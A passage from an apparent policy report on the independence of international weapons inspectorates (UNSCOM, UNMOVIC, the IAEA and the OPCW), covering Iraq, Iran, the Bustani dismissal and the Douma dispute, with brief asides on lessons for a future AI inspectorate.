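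In August 1998 Iraq stopped all inspections except routine monitoring of sites it had already declared. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and never returned. The main newspaper reports about spying appeared after the bombing, so they cannot have caused the breakdown, but they made it harder to send UNSCOM back.

Iraq had other reasons to stop cooperating. Duelfer thinks its leaders had concluded that the United States would never agree to lift the oil embargo, whatever the inspectors reported. Buchanan mentions Iraqi frustration that the Council had not rewarded progress on the nuclear file, where few questions remained. France was impatient about the contracts it was losing. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Trevor Findlay, a specialist in treaty compliance, treats the spying allegations as an excuse that Iraq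 exploited. The excuse was credible because much of the underlying complaint was true.

### The Amorim panel and Resolution 1284

Early in 1999 the Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, how inspections might resume. The panel recommended a new, fully independent inspectorate. Its staff would be UN employees instead of people on loan, partly to keep national intelligence agents out of the teams. In December the Council created UNMOVIC through Resolution 1284, with France, Russia and China abstaining. Annan appointed Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, to run it, and the Council approved the choice.

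| Link in the chain | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The chairman asked governments for people | The UN recruited staff itself and kept a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries |
| Pay | Governments paid the professional staff | The UN paid nearly everyone, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Instructions | Chief inspectors answered to the chairman | Chief inspectors answered to a director of operations under the chairman |
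| Reports | To the Council, every three months and later every six | To the Council every three months, with advice from a 16-member College of Commissioners |
| Removal | The chairman could ask a government to take someone back | The chairman could decline to renew a contract |

UNMOVIC also tried to depend less on governments for information. It bought commercial satellite images, which had become much sharper since the early 1990s, and owned most of its equipment. Blix promised that UNMOVIC would receive intelligence from governments but give them none in return. UNMOVIC still used American U-2 and French Mirage flights free of charge, however, and governments lent it a few medical and communications specialists.

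Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues for regular two-way contact between inspectors and intelligence agencies instead of a one-way rule. Agencies could then learn which of their tips were wrong, and she wants protection against misuse by either side. She also asks how much of what the UN inspectors knew ever reached American intelligence. A better-informed CIA might have made fewer mistakes about Iraq, so leaks may have benefits as well as dangers.

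### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq had complained about spies, but the new staffing rules did not change its mind, and it refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It gave way in late 2002, when the Security Council had united behind Resolution 1441, which threatened enforcement, and American troops were gathering in the region.

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The Iraqis never refused entry and caused little delay, even when the inspectors gave almost no notice. They were less helpful about surveillance flights and private interviews with scientists. Blix told the Council that Iraq was cooperating well on process but remained evasive on substance, and he listed at least 100 unanswered questions, many of them about missing quantities of anthrax and the nerve agent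 VX.

The inspectors found a few old chemical shells and some missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres, which they had begun to destroy when they had to leave. They found no stocks of banned weapons and no factories for making them. According to the Arms Control Association, they also credibly refuted American claims that Iraq had built mobile biological laboratories and drones for spreading biological agents.

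After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC had, with relatively free access, and failed to overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. Mathews puts the announced cost of the American search at about $900 million over a year, compared with $25–30 million a year for UNSCOM. She calls the UN's pre-war assessments "remarkably close" to what searchers later found.

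UNMOVIC had reported to the Council that it could find no banned weapons in Iraq, but that Iraq had not accounted for everything it once possessed. It had not told the Council that Iraq was free of such weapons. A government could cite the failure to find weapons to argue for more inspections, or the gaps in Iraq's accounting to argue for war.

UNSCOM's record also looks better in hindsight. Ekéus, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the Iraq Survey Group judged UNSCOM and the IAEA to have finished their task by 1997. He is defending his own work, but Mathews also credits the inspectors with eliminating most, if not all, of Iraq's banned weapons. If they are right, the seconded experts did their job well and then spent two years pursuing weapons that were mostly gone. Duelfer, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, still believed in 2000 that Iraq had kept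 some banned weapons.

### Why the new rules did not win over the doubters

Shortly before UNMOVIC began work, Vice President Dick Cheney called such inspections "at best useless", the Arms Control Association reports. Other members of the Bush administration called them a "sham". Neither remark was about who paid the inspectors. The Amorim panel had designed its reforms to answer Iraq's complaint, shared by some Council members, that UNSCOM was too close to Washington. But the United States and Britain, which had been UNSCOM's closest supporters, dismissed UNMOVIC's results in 2003.

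Many American officials did not believe that inspectors could find well-hidden weapons. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, had written before his appointment that even the best UN inspectors had almost no chance of finding hidden weapons sites in a country the size of Iraq. Making inspectors independent cannot remove that doubt. Suppose a government starts out 90% sure of a violation and does not suspect the inspectors of following orders. With the invented error rates from the earlier calculation (90% of violations caught, 2% false alarms), it will still put the chance of a violation at 48% after a clean report. If it thinks the inspectors catch only half of violations, it will put the chance at 82%.

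Kay's view had some basis, since UNSCOM had missed a lot before 1995. But Mathews replies that, besides visiting sites, inspectors interview scientists at length, trace purchases and compare accounts, which is how UNSCOM had uncovered the biological programme.

Politics also affected how governments treated the inspectors. A government that has decided on war has little use for findings that weaken the case for it, while one that opposes the war has good reason to praise the inspectors. After the invasion, France and Russia were open to letting UNMOVIC give a final judgement on Iraq's compliance, while the United States wanted to close it down. By then there was little doubt about the quality of UNMOVIC's work, so the disagreement can hardly have been about staffing.

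### What the reform may have cost

Some supporters of UNSCOM thought the Council had weakened the inspectorate to placate Iraq. The Washington Institute, a think tank, published a summary of a talk making this argument before UNMOVIC had entered Iraq. According to the summary, UNSCOM had been largely free to carry out the Council's policy as it saw fit, but Resolution 1284 gave the Council a much larger role in management and shifted the emphasis from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman. The summary adds that some Council members were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms control specialists, and that he was resisting.

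Duelfer makes a more practical objection to UN employment. If a seconded inspector leaked information, UNSCOM could call the inspector's government and have the person home in two days. A UN employee could appeal, and UNSCOM might have no evidence to show an appeal board except the word of a defector in another country. UNMOVIC answers that the chairman can decline to renew an unsuitable employee's fixed-term contract, but that takes longer than sending a seconded inspector home, and a leak can do its damage within a week.

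UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and gave every inspector several weeks of training. UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days and everybody else none. UNMOVIC could also send the same people back to a site, which UNSCOM often could not do because its inspectors had returned to their jobs at home. But UNMOVIC admits to a "tug of war" over its few experienced people, who were needed in Iraq and also in New York, to write reports. An AI inspectorate would probably have a similar problem, because few people have managed a very large training run and most of them work for companies in the countries it would be inspecting.

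The charge that UNMOVIC lost its independence from the Council is harder to support from its record. UNSCOM had never been able to defy the Council for long, because its authority in Iraq depended entirely on the Council's support. UNSCOM also had commissioners, and most of them echoed their countries' views. Blix's reports praised Iraq's cooperation on access but also listed unanswered questions. They gave neither camp on the Council what it wanted, so if the Council meant its supervision to steer him, it worked badly.

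### What two cases can support

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC differed in more than staffing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of staffing. UNSCOM worked in Iraq for seven years, starting when the country had large stocks of weapons. UNMOVIC worked there for under four months, when almost none were left. It had better sensors and satellite images, as well as UNSCOM's files, and an army was on Iraq's border when it arrived. UNMOVIC suggests that its wider mix of nationalities helped it gain near-perfect access. That may be partly true, but Iraq had refused to admit the same inspectorate until it faced invasion.

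UNMOVIC's success also does not show that its staff would have been as good as UNSCOM's at finding a hidden programme. Its inspectors avoided a false alarm, which is valuable, but because Iraq had no weapons to find, their ability to detect a well-hidden arsenal was not tested.

The two cases do support the narrower claim that UN employment and one-way intelligence are not enough to make governments accept a finding. UNMOVIC had both, and the United States and Britain still did not accept its findings. One such case is enough to show this, even if the circumstances were unusual. The evidence that secondment harmed UNSCOM comes more from what happened inside UNSCOM than from comparing it with UNMOVIC. Staff passed information to their governments, Gateway existed, and Iraq used the American presence to argue for excluding inspectors. No one knows how long UNSCOM would have lasted without those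 problems, because the Council was already divided over the embargo.

UNMOVIC warns that many of its lessons may not apply elsewhere. The Council imposed both inspectorates on a defeated country and gave them the right to go anywhere at any time, which no state is likely to grant voluntarily. Iraq had no inspectors of its own to send to Washington or London and, unlike a party to an ordinary treaty, could not lawfully withdraw.

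## The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors

Unlike UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, the IAEA is a permanent body. It has existed since 1957 and sends inspectors to countries that have agreed to receive them. Its checks on civilian nuclear material are called safeguards. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept them.

The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and its model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, set out most of the chain of command. The Agency drew up INFCIRC/153 after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, as a template for its agreements with individual states.

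### Who appoints, pays and instructs the inspectors

Under the IAEA's Statute, a Director General heads the staff and hires the inspectors. A Board of Governors from 35 member states appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of a General Conference of all member states. The Director General must put competence and integrity first in hiring, but must also consider each member's contributions and recruit from a wide range of regions. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

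UNSCOM's recruits made a similar promise while their governments kept paying them. The IAEA pays its own inspectors, so they have less to lose by displeasing their governments. They may still have something to lose, because the Statute calls for as few permanent staff as possible, and an inspector who expects to return to a national laboratory or ministry has reason to stay on good terms with it.

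The ban covers instructions from outside the Agency, but the Board is part of the Agency, and the Director General works under the Board's authority and control. Governments that may not give orders to an inspector can therefore act together through the Board to give orders to the Director General, who is in charge of the inspectors.

Each year the outgoing Board gives seats on the next Board to the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the agency's eight regions has no state among the ten, the Board also chooses the most advanced state in that region. The General Conference elects another 22 members for two-year terms. A leading nuclear power can therefore keep its seat indefinitely, while most elected members must step down after one term. No government has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting.

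The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 of the Board's 35 governments could block it. Members pay on a scale modelled on the UN's. A member that falls behind keeps its vote until it owes two years' contributions, so a large contributor can withhold a lot of money before losing its vote. Governments can also make voluntary contributions and lend equipment or specialists, some of whom stay on their government's payroll. This support can influence which methods the Agency is able to develop, but it doesn't let donors dictate a finding.

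### Which inspectors a state can refuse

Before an inspector can work in a country, the Director General sends its government the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The government has 30 days to reply. It can object then or at any later time, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, a host needed grounds to remove an inspector it had already accepted.

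If a state keeps refusing inspectors and this hampers inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The state may also send escorts with the inspectors, as long as the escorts don't cause delays.

### From a measurement to the Security Council

Inspection starts with the accounts each country keeps of its nuclear material. These cover areas, such as part of a fuel plant, where the country can measure everything that enters and leaves. The inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. For each area, the Agency then states, with a margin of error, how much material is unaccounted for, which is the difference between the amount recorded and the amount physically present.

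Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 300 and ships out 320. Its books should show 480 kilograms. If the inspectors find 477, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The shortfall may come from imprecise measurement if the margin of error is four kilograms, but if the margin is one, the operator has to explain it. A biased inspector would find it hard to slant the figure because the operator has measured the same material. Bias can enter more easily later, when the Agency decides whether to believe the operator's explanation.

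The Agency gives its results and conclusions to the inspected state. It may not publish what it has learned or pass it to other governments, but it can give the Board specific information that the Agency needs to do its job. This exception matters because the Board's 35 member governments may include the inspected state's enemies. The Board can also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the states concerned agree.

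Inspectors report any non-compliance by a state to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's technical assistance. Any binding action by the Security Council needs nine votes and no veto.

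Under the model agreement, the Board can refer a state to the Security Council without finding that it has diverted anything. It is enough that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, though the Board must first give the state a reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Otherwise a state could avoid referral simply by refusing inspectors access. But outsiders learn from a referral on these grounds only that the inspectors could not check.

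### What the Agency missed before the 1990s

According to Baker, the early safeguards system missed some weapons programmes, but all of them were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. Iraq came close despite the inspections.

The model agreement helps explain why inspectors missed them. On routine visits, inspectors could only examine records and go to "strategic points" chosen in advance at declared facilities. They could spend at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor, and usually had to give a week's notice. The Agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and get its agreement. If the state refused, the dispute could go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board could demand urgent action, but by then a state with something to hide would have been warned.

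The main failure in Iraq was the inspectors' limited mandate, because even an inspector free of all government influence would have had no greater right to search undeclared sites. National inspectors would have had the same problem, as American inspectors under the INF Treaty did in East Germany.

However, governments had written that weak mandate. In 1970 the Board set up a committee to advise it on what the agreements should contain. The resulting text required the Agency to ask for as little information as it could, keep routine inspections to a minimum and avoid hampering the nuclear industry. The rules already kept inspectors away from secret sites, so no government needed to order an inspector to ignore one. The Statute's ban on outside instructions does not prevent this kind of control.

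It is harder to tell whether the Agency was also too timid. Baker reports that it has investigated suspected sites much more often under later agreements, which made such investigations politically easier. That suggests it had been reluctant to use a power it already had on paper. It may have been deferring to the governments on its Board, or it may have had few leads.

After Iraq, governments strengthened the system. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to states' safeguards agreements. States that adopt it declare more of their activities, including some at facilities that hold no nuclear material, and the Agency can investigate suspected sites more easily. But a state can decline the protocol and keep the older, weaker arrangement.

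Better access is of little use if inspectors don't know where to look, and they still depend partly on intelligence agencies to tell them. Under the Statute, members should share whatever information they judge helpful, so a government can report its rivals and keep quiet about its friends. The Agency can check a tip by visiting the site and taking its own measurements, but it can't do this for a tip that a government withholds. Governments that supply information may also receive some from the inspectors, as happened with UNSCOM.

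### Iran removes the enrichment experts

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors with long experience of uranium enrichment, the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken much further, material for a bomb. It had recently removed another inspector. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023), but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. He put the loss at about a third of the Agency's core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

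Iran called its removal of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). That week, the four governments had led a call at the IAEA's Board for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran's stated reason did not accuse the inspectors of any mistake.

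The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that Grossi protested to the Board in November, but the Board took no action. Iran had weakened the inspections without refusing all inspectors, since generalists could still visit its enrichment plants. An AI inspectorate that relied on a few people who understood very large training runs would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

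### Accusations of bias and leaks

Iran has complained for years that the Agency leaks. In August 2015, after the Associated Press published details from a confidential document about Iran's Parchin military site, Iran's ambassador to the Agency demanded full protection for such information. In 2025 Iran also accused the Agency of passing documents to Israel. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, replied that some of the papers Iranian media had produced as proof were public records of Grossi's visits. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents* recounts the Agency's own complaint that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents.

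The Parchin story shows that confidential papers leaked, but not that an inspector leaked them. The Agency may give specific information to the Board, so dozens of diplomats and their ministries can also have access to it.

Iran's charges of bias are broader. In a note to the Board in September 2026, published in Arabic by Mehr News Agency, Iran's mission in Vienna claimed that the IAEA had revised its conclusions on questions it had already settled, and that pressure from certain states had kept it from acting impartially. The mission also criticized Grossi for making public political statements and for not condemning the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

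Most of these complaints concern how the Agency presented its findings, not what it measured. Grossi's silence about an attack would not make the analysis of a uranium sample inaccurate. But the Agency's reports also involve judgements, such as whether Iran's explanation of the traces is believable, and Grossi has called some of Iran's answers "not credible". A government that already thinks he favours its enemies is unlikely to trust those judgements.

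### Access since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had not complied with its obligations, because it had failed to explain the uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks. The Agency stopped its work on the ground for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and relied on commercial satellite images, according to an IAEA report (2025). On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

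Inspectors returned that August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power station, with permission from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In September Grossi and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already started the process of restoring UN sanctions. In November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's uranium and bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement terminated.

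Nuclear facilities came under attack again in a new war that began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that under the Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, yet it had put off doing so three times. Governments, rather than the inspectors, decided when the case went to the Security Council.

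Inspectors visited Bushehr again on 12–15 September 2026 but, as of mid-November, had not returned to the bombed sites. Before the 2025 attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material often enough to detect within a month that a bomb's worth has gone missing, so this check was more than a year overdue. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there the day the strikes began and that the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

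On 13 November the Agency reported that it could not rule out diversion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return gradually. But Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told Iranian television that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

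Nobody disputes that inspectors have been unable to enter the bombed plants. Iran blames the attacks, while the Western governments on the Board blame Iran. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They objected to the Board's decision but not to the Agency's account of what it had been able to see. The referral is unlikely to lead to action because Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

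Iran's ambassador argues that safe access to the damaged sites is impossible. But Iran has also refused to provide updated accounts of its nuclear material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. It may have another reason for refusing. According to Radio Farda, Iran says the inspections are meant to find out how much damage the attacks did. An inspection could also show where the surviving uranium is. The United States has a seat on the Board, which can receive specific information about inspections, so Iran could reasonably fear that an accurate report would help American planners choose their next targets. Hiring inspectors who are more independent would not remove that fear, because the fear is about who reads the report.

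A government that wants to build a bomb in secret could make the same argument. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell which motive explains Iran's refusal.

### Inspecting countries without nuclear weapons

The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. These five do not have to accept the safeguards that the treaty imposes on its other members, but they can vote when the Board judges other countries. Israel, which helped to bomb Iran's safeguarded plants, has never joined the treaty. Critics complain that inspection therefore falls on states without nuclear weapons, while powerful states are largely exempt.

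The complaint is as old as the treaty. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan, both American allies, were among the countries that cared most about it, because their nuclear industries would be open to inspection while those of their American and British competitors would not. In 1967 the United States offered to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. These offers helped persuade industrial countries to join the treaty.

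Defenders of the system also argue that safeguards check a promise not to build nuclear weapons, which the five recognized nuclear-weapon states never made. Inspecting a civilian reactor in a country that may legally own bombs would reveal little about its arsenal. For much of the time since 1988, American and Russian inspectors have checked some of each other's nuclear weapons under separate treaties.

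This explains why the inspections differ, but it does little to answer the complaint about fairness. The 1967 offers left out military activities, and no treaty inspections of American or Russian long-range weapons remain. Unequal treatment gives Iran and its supporters a reason to reject the Board's judgement, though it does not make a measurement in Iran less accurate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI agency on the IAEA's model. Such an agency could not do its job if it exempted the powerful countries in a similar way, because they carry out the largest training runs.

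## Chemical weapons and nuclear tests: secretariats that report and states that judge

IAEA inspectors report suspected breaches, and the governments on its Board decide what to do about them. Two later treaties divide the work similarly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors.

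### The OPCW's chain of command

Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Conference of all member states appoints the OPCW's Director-General for four years, with one possible renewal. The Director-General hires and supervises the inspectors. As at the IAEA, neither the Director-General nor the inspectors may take instructions from a government, and member states fund the organization on a scale based on the UN's.

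The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and lets staff serve for only seven years. The limit opens posts to more nationalities, but every inspector will soon need another employer, possibly a government laboratory or a chemical company. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a brain drain. Trapp (2019) reports in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the OPCW had to relax the limit and rehire former inspectors when it needed experienced people for Syria. Trapp, a chemist, advised the convention's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

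An Executive Council of 41 member states considers suspected breaches. Its decisions need 28 votes, two-thirds of all members, and no state has a veto. Trapp notes that the convention is vague about who finally decides whether a state has complied. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. For about 15 years the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus, so it often postponed those it could not agree on.

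Inspectors cannot measure whether a state has broken the convention, so they turn that legal question into technical ones they can answer, such as whether a sample contains sarin. The OPCW sends samples, along with control samples, to outside laboratories that have passed its regular tests. If a government disputes the result, it has to explain why the laboratories got it wrong.

### What inspectors may see at a chemical plant

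Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to check what a state has declared. By June 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society (ACS), which describes the visits as cooperative. A pesticide maker that complies with the convention may still have many trade secrets to protect from competitors, so inspectors may request only the information they need and must intrude as little as possible.

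The rules on managed access are most detailed for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of a sample to whether chemicals on the convention's lists are present, so that inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. It may also let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. A host that withholds full access must try to show its compliance some other way. The inspectors report how much access they got.

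Chemical weapons inspectors can run a yes-or-no test on a sample because governments have agreed on lists of chemicals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A limit on FLOP would at least give them a number to check.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In 2000 the members renewed his term until May 2005 by acclamation. But in February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. American officials accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has since said that the United States wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention, which could have put OPCW inspectors there before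 the 2003 invasion.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that in March an American motion of no confidence won 17 votes in the Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the 28 it needed. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions count against a motion in the Council but not in the Conference, where two thirds of those voting is enough, so the March motion would have passed under the Conference's rule.

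Bustani took the case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its highest body. The judges disagreed and held that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be vulnerable to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, and Bustani had no such hearing. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded him his salary to the end of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

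The ruling came 15 months after Bustani's removal, too late to protect him. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had already replaced him. The governments that wanted him out had succeeded, and the organisation paid the damages. The ruling might make members more careful in future. It does not suggest that any inspector changed a finding in 2002, but the staff had seen a powerful member get their director-general removed, and the ban on instructions had not prevented it.

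### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Director-General chooses the team and gives the host at least 12 hours' notice. The Council has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention, but stopping one requires the votes of three quarters of its members, or 31 votes. The team's report goes to every member state. The Council then decides whether there has been a breach, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection.

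No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection when Trapp wrote in 2019, and there appears to have been no request since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first years without asking for an inspection. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the agent. Britain also hinted that Russia had an undeclared weapons programme, but Trapp notes that it never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW.

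Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. A patron could not easily block an inspection in the Council, because it would need 30 other governments to vote with it. Inspections in Syria were even harder to block, because in 2013 the Council instructed inspectors to visit any site that a member named as part of Syria's weapons programme, and gave itself no vote to stop them. Trapp reports that no member used this power either.

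He suggests that governments feared the political risks, and that a badly run inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. An accuser must also provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is gone, the suspect can cite their report as evidence of compliance. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have taken that risk and requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

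### How Syria changed the inspectors' job

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta had led Western governments to threaten strikes. The OPCW and the UN eliminated the weapons Syria declared. When reports of new attacks emerged in 2014, the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission with Syria's consent instead of using the convention's formal procedures. Trapp thinks this flexibility made the mission easier to accuse of bias, because member states had never negotiated its terms of reference or standard of proof. Such special missions also usually relied on voluntary trust funds, so they needed willing donors.

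The mission could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate body created by the UN Security Council identified the attackers until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal after the body had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. At the OPCW's Executive Council, the United States and others proposed holding Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, while Iran and Russia proposed a text that questioned the investigation. The Executive Council agreed on neither, but it had no power to withdraw the investigators' report, which any government could still use.

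In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Some members maintain that this rewrote the convention. In theory, the new Investigation and Identification Team gathers facts and governments still judge compliance. In practice, once investigators conclude that a state's air force dropped a chemical weapon, governments have little to decide beyond whether they believe the finding and how to respond. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the team's first findings, in 2020, as the secretariat's first formal charge that a member had used chemical weapons.

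The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored them in July 2026, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Governments can reverse a penalty in this way without asking the investigators to revise their findings.

### The dispute over Douma

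Dozens of people died in Douma, another suburb of Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Syria and Russia denied using chemical weapons and accused insurgents of staging an attack, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* (2020). A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. Before the inspectors could report any findings, all five governments had taken public positions on whether Syria had used chemical weapons.

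The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, but AP noted that it had no mandate to assign blame. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian government responsible for an attack that killed 43 people, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The team said it had pursued other explanations but found nothing concrete to support them. Its head, Oñate (2023), explained in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that the OPCW gave the report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General for their consideration.

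Two OPCW inspectors disputed the 2019 finding. One of them, Ian Henderson, wrote an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma, which appeared on a website in May 2019. He concluded that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand and that they had not fallen from an aircraft. He also argued that one cylinder was too lightly damaged to have made the hole in the roof beneath it, according to *OPCW Forced To Pay Damages To Whistleblower* by the307, an anonymous newsletter that calls the attack a false flag.

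Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report, objected that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Mate reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that German military toxicologists had told the mission the same thing in June 2018, and that the OPCW has since acknowledged leaving information from toxicologists out of the published report. Mate, who has campaigned on the inspectors' behalf, treats the omission as proof of a cover-up. In *OPCW admits it suppressed key dissenter in Douma chemical cover-up*, Whelan blames a few people in key positions, who he believes served powerful outsiders. He counts Bustani among his supporters.

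The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the organisation's side, calling the two men Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators, supervised by the Deputy Director-General, interviewed 29 people, but both inspectors refused to cooperate. They found that Inspector A, who wrote the engineering assessment, had played a minor supporting role in the mission. Against instructions, he had engaged university professors to help him and given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. Inspector B had agreed in writing to the interim report and, after leaving the OPCW in August 2018, had kept discussing confidential material with former colleagues. The investigators could not establish who had published the assessment.

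The OPCW's main reply to the dissenters was that most of the analysis took place in the mission's last seven months, when neither man was working on it. During that time the mission consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. This is a good reason to give Henderson's assessment less weight, but it doesn't explain why the final report left out the toxicologists. The inquiry examined breaches of confidentiality, so it could not settle who was right about Douma.

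Director-General Fernando Arias said the two were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", infonews.ca (2020) reported. The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. In 2026 he won an appeal before the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani. Almassian, who sympathises with Whelan, writes in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the judges found the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, and awarded him 20,000 euros plus costs. They did not rule on the evidence from Douma. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) criticises those who have used the award to revive the claim that the attack was staged, and describes the evidence for a chemical attack as abundant.

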